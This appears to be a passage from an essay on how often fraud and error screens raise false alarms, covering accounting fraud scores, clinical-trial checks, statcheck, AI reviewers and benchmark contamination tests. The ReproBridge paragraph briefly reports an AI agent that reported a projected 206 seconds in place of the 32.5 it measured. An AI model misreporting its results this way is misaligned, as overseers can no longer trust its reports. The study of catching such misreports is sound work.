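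Auditors have to investigate each flagged company. In *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, Beneish (2023) estimates that catching a fraud brings an average benefit of $156 million and a false alarm costs an average of $1.2 million, so an auditor would break even at 130 false alarms for each fraud caught. With 310 fraudulent firms and about 136,000 observations of honest ones, the newer models would produce about 250 false alarms for each fraud caught, based on their error rates.

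*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) concludes that all seven models it compares, including the M-score, are too costly for auditors. Even the best model produced more than 100 false alarms per fraud. The M-score's early error rates imply 24 false alarms per fraud in the 10,000-company example, or 63 with the larger count of honest observations. The score may do worse over a long record than it did in its first test.

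### Clinical trials and p-values

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, looks for clinical trials whose treatment groups were too similar or too different before treatment began. Random assignment should leave small differences in age, weight and other measures. Invented data can make the groups too alike, and faulty randomisation can make them too different. The Open University explains that Carlisle's method combines the p-values for all these comparisons into a single measure, but relies on statistical assumptions that aren't always appropriate. Rounded or skewed data, for example, can cause false alarms.

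In 2017 Carlisle applied the test to thousands of trials in eight journals and flagged 98, of which journals had already retracted 16, according to Retraction Watch (2017). CBS News' *Why a major study on the Mediterranean diet was retracted* reports that Carlisle had flagged 11 of 934 trials in the New England Journal of Medicine, and that the journal then contacted each flagged trial's authors. Carlisle was wrong about five of the trials, and in five others the authors had used the wrong terminology.

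The last was a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet with 7,500 participants. One site had let people join alongside a member of their household, so the assignment wasn't truly random. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version with the same main conclusion.

Six of the 11 flags identified a real error, a predictive value of 55%, but only one identified an error that led to a retraction. The journal's editor found no fraud. Eleven cases are too few to show that such flags never indicate fraud, since a true share as high as 24% could still produce none in 11. The detection rate is unknown because the journal didn't investigate the other 923 trials.

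The program statcheck does a simpler check, recalculating p-values in psychology papers from the other numbers reported with them. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, gives the example of a test statistic of 1.91 with 58 degrees of freedom, reported with p < .05. The correct p-value is .06, which is not statistically significant.

Nuijten and her colleagues compared statcheck with checks done by hand. According to a reader's comment on her article, statcheck flagged 29 of 34 inconsistent results and 19 of 651 consistent ones, so 60% of its flags were right. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* gives detection rates of 85% to 100% and false alarm rates of up to 4%, depending on the settings. Statcheck recognises only about 60% of reported results because it needs them in a standard format. *statcheck is flawed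 by design* (2024) cites an estimate that the detection rate falls to 52% when the unrecognised results are included.

Nuijten also reports an overall accuracy of at least 96%, but a program that never flagged anything would score about 95%.

The table's 2.9% is the false alarm rate for a single p-value, not for a whole paper. If false alarms were independent, a paper with 20 correct results would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice they cluster in certain kinds of analysis, so some papers will get several and most will get none.

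### Screens for machine-learning results

*ReproBridge* (2026) had AI agents rerun experiments from 36 machine-learning papers. An agent can report the expected number without doing the work, so a second AI audited the record of each run. One agent measured a time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection for a larger dataset. Both numbers were within the accepted range, so the substitution could be detected only from the record.

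Two people checked 818 of the results and found 39 invalid. OpenAI's Codex had caught 31 of these and Anthropic's Claude 24, and each had raised four false alarms. The 818 results came from only eight papers, so the error rates could be quite different for other papers. Codex and Claude also disagreed about 838 matching results that the model Claude Sonnet 5 had produced from the original code. Codex rejected 51 of them and Claude rejected four.

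In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. When they checked 316 of its flags themselves, they confirmed 263, or 83%. But the system flagged at least one error in 99.2% of the papers, so a flag alone hardly distinguishes one paper from another. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typo in a formula.

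Studies of AI reviewers also use "false-positive rate" in different ways. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), it means the share of clearly wrong flags among all flags on papers without planted errors, not the share of honest papers that get a flag. This rate was below 10% for most systems and reached 22.7% for one. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to nine, but its rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) measures how many planted errors AI reviewers catch but not how many false alarms they raise. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones, so the detection rates may not apply to ordinary papers.

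A common contamination test shows a model the first part of a benchmark question and checks whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tried this on seven models with 60 recent competition problems that most of the models couldn't have seen. The test wrongly flagged 2.1% of cases when it showed the first 60% of each problem, and 13.1% when it showed the first 80%. These problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem before.

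Requiring an exact match removed the false alarms at 60% but left 8.6% at 80%. The test also seems to miss contamination. It barely flagged two models built from heavily flagged ones, perhaps because further training had removed the exact wording but not the advantage.

### Why the measured rates are uncertain

Undetected frauds count as honest in these studies, as Bollen pointed out for hedge funds. If 200 of the 8,575 uncharged funds were frauds and the score flagged half of them, about 198 of its 955 flags would be correct, or 21% instead of 10%.

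The known frauds are also a biased sample. Dechow (2011) notes that the SEC has a limited budget and pursues companies where the evidence is strong, often after the companies have corrected their accounts or an insider has come forward. These cases are probably easier to detect than most, which inflates the measured detection rate.

Flagged results that were later cleared could correct some of these errors, but investigators seldom publish what they found. The New England Journal of Medicine is an exception. Carlisle's analysis also covered 518 trials in the medical journal JAMA, but JAMA had not systematically reviewed them when CBS News reported the story.

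Researchers also tend to tune thresholds on cases they already know. Beneish complained that two rival accounting models had no credible record of predicting frauds after publication, and that a later test of one covered nearly the same years as the original study. Publishing a screen can weaken it. Bilney warns that dishonest fund managers may change their methods once they know which patterns raise suspicion.

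Estimates of how common honest success is can also be wrong. In 2010, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers estimated that 75% of US mutual funds have zero alpha after costs and only 0.6% have positive alpha. They assumed that funds with positive or negative alpha have p-values near zero, while the p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of the zero-alpha funds should then have p-values above 0.5, so if 300 of 1,000 funds do, the estimate is 600 zero-alpha funds.

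But returns are noisy, so some funds with real skill also have high p-values. If 75 of the 300 are such funds, the true number with zero alpha is 450. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found in simulations that the method wrongly assigns zero alpha to 65% of funds with an alpha of plus or minus 2% a year, and to 90% of funds with an alpha of plus or minus 1%. Even two hundred years of data might not be enough for accurate estimates. So an investigator who believes that only 0.6% of funds beat the market will be too suspicious of funds that seem to.

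### No census of doubted AI results

Nobody seems to have published a census of AI results that looked too good, with the outcome of each case. There are reviews of leakage in particular fields, mostly medical ones:

- *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) finds clear leakage in six of 32 studies and possible leakage in ten more.
- *REFORMS* cites a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes, of which 45 reported only how well a model fitted its own training data.
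- *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) classes 14 papers as having high leakage and five as having low leakage.

These shares range from 19% to 74%. If they were base rates of false claims, a test with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would have a predictive value between 79% and 98%. But leakage doesn't always make a claim false. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports that training on later data raised AUC by only 0.023 on average, even on datasets that changed over time.

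The kidney papers with high leakage had a mean accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 80.2% for the others, so unusually high accuracy may be a useful warning sign in that field. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) finds that the highest scores on two pathology benchmarks came from models whose training data overlapped with more than 90% of the test cases. One model was three to eight points more accurate on leaked cases than on clean ones, though the leaked cases may also have been easier. Neither review tested how often a high score is a false alarm.

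The M-score's best-known success was flagging Enron before its collapse, but it missed WorldCom in 2001. A list of famous frauds like these can suggest a detection rate, but it can't supply a false alarm rate because it contains no honest companies.

Adding famous results that turned out to be real, such as AlphaFold's, doesn't solve the problem, because the press covers some outcomes more than others. Suppose critics flag 1,000 AI results, of which 100 are false. If journalists report half of the false results but only 1% of the 900 honest ones, readers will hear of 50 justified flags and nine false alarms. They will think about 85% of flags are right, when only 10% are.

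### When more surprising claims are true

Rapid progress makes limits based on past performance less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and an investigator flags any result far above the previous record. If the investigator flags half of the false claims and 1% of the honest ones, there will be 50 justified flags and nine false alarms, so 85% of the flags will be justified. If progress speeds up until 10% of honest claims are far above the old record, there will be 90 false alarms, and only 36% of the flags will be justified. If the share of false claims also halves, that figure will fall to 21%.

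This problem affects limits based on human records, earlier models or experts' sense of what is plausible, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 showed. It does not affect limits set by a correctly applied proof or a chip's peak speed.

The share of false claims could also rise, because AI makes it easier to produce wrong papers as well as right ones. Bianchi and colleagues' system found an average of 3.8 errors per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Most were minor, so this doesn't show that more of the main claims were false. Submissions to another conference, ICLR, grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. If all the papers were honest, a screen with a false alarm rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about ten in 2018 and 196 in 2026.

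### The value of a second check

A second check can make a weak flag much more informative. If a flag has a predictive value of 10%, the odds that a flagged claim is false are 1 to 9. Suppose 80% of false results and 4% of honest ones fail the second check, which makes a false result 20 times as likely to fail. If the claim fails, the odds that it is false rise to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If it passes, the probability falls to about 2%.

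A second check works only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If both rely on the same mistaken ceiling, an honest result that failed the first is likely to fail the second too. If the second check wrongly flags 40% of the honest results that failed the first, failing it raises the probability that a result is overclaimed only from 10% to 18%.

| Check | Main cost | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
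| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh test data | Writing new questions or collecting new cases | Whether the score depends on having seen the old test | Whether a lower score means leakage or a harder test |
| Private test set | Keeping questions secret and running the models | How models compare on questions they haven't seen | Whether the answer key is right, since outsiders can't inspect it |
| Outside replication | Computing time and skilled work | Whether others can obtain the result | Whether the original data contain leakage, if the replicators reuse them |
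| Formal proof | Writing every step in code | Whether a precise mathematical statement is true | Whether it is the statement that people care about |

Fresh data are easiest to get when someone else already produces them. Anand used problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest held after all seven models were released. But the contest has only 30 problems, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. New questions can also resemble old ones. Other researchers had found that problems similar to several from the 2025 AIME were online before that year's contest.

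Writing a new test to match an old one takes more work. Braun notes that GSM1k's developers matched it to GSM8K on how often people solved the questions, how many steps the solutions needed and how large the answers were. Most benchmarks have no such counterpart. A private test can stay useful for longer, but developers who submit many models to it can still pick a score that is high by luck.

A failed replication is not strong evidence that a result is false. People had successfully rerun every experiment in *ReproBridge* five times, but AI agents working from the original code failed to get a valid match for 11% to 32% of the results, depending on the model. With repaired code and clear instructions, the failure rate fell to between 5% and 9%. Preparing the code and instructions cost about $140 per paper in AI usage, excluding hardware and human review. The repaired code can preserve the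 original researchers' mistakes.

A formal proof is the most conclusive of these checks, but it applies only to claims that people can state mathematically. It can't establish that a model will diagnose new patients correctly.

### The harm of a wrong accusation

Asking a question requires much weaker evidence than accusing someone in public. If a regulator sent a private letter to each of the 955 hedge funds that Bollen and Pool's score would flag, about 860 uncharged funds would have to spend some time replying. If it published the names, investors might withdraw money from honest funds before anyone could check.

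Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted a report on each one on PubPeer, a public research forum. According to PsychOpen, some of the alleged errors were false alarms, and some researchers felt denounced. The German Psychological Society objected that nobody had checked the reports with the papers' authors before posting them.

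Fear of causing such harm can also stop people from using a screen. Beneish says lawyers at large accounting firms opposed fraud models because a wrongly flagged client might sue.

The New England Journal of Medicine avoided most of these problems by asking the authors privately first, and it resolved ten of its 11 cases within a week. Five of the cases were terminology errors, so a confirmed flag is not proof of dishonesty. For an AI result, the equivalent first step is to ask the developers for the test data, the code and the number of attempts, without suggesting that they cheated.
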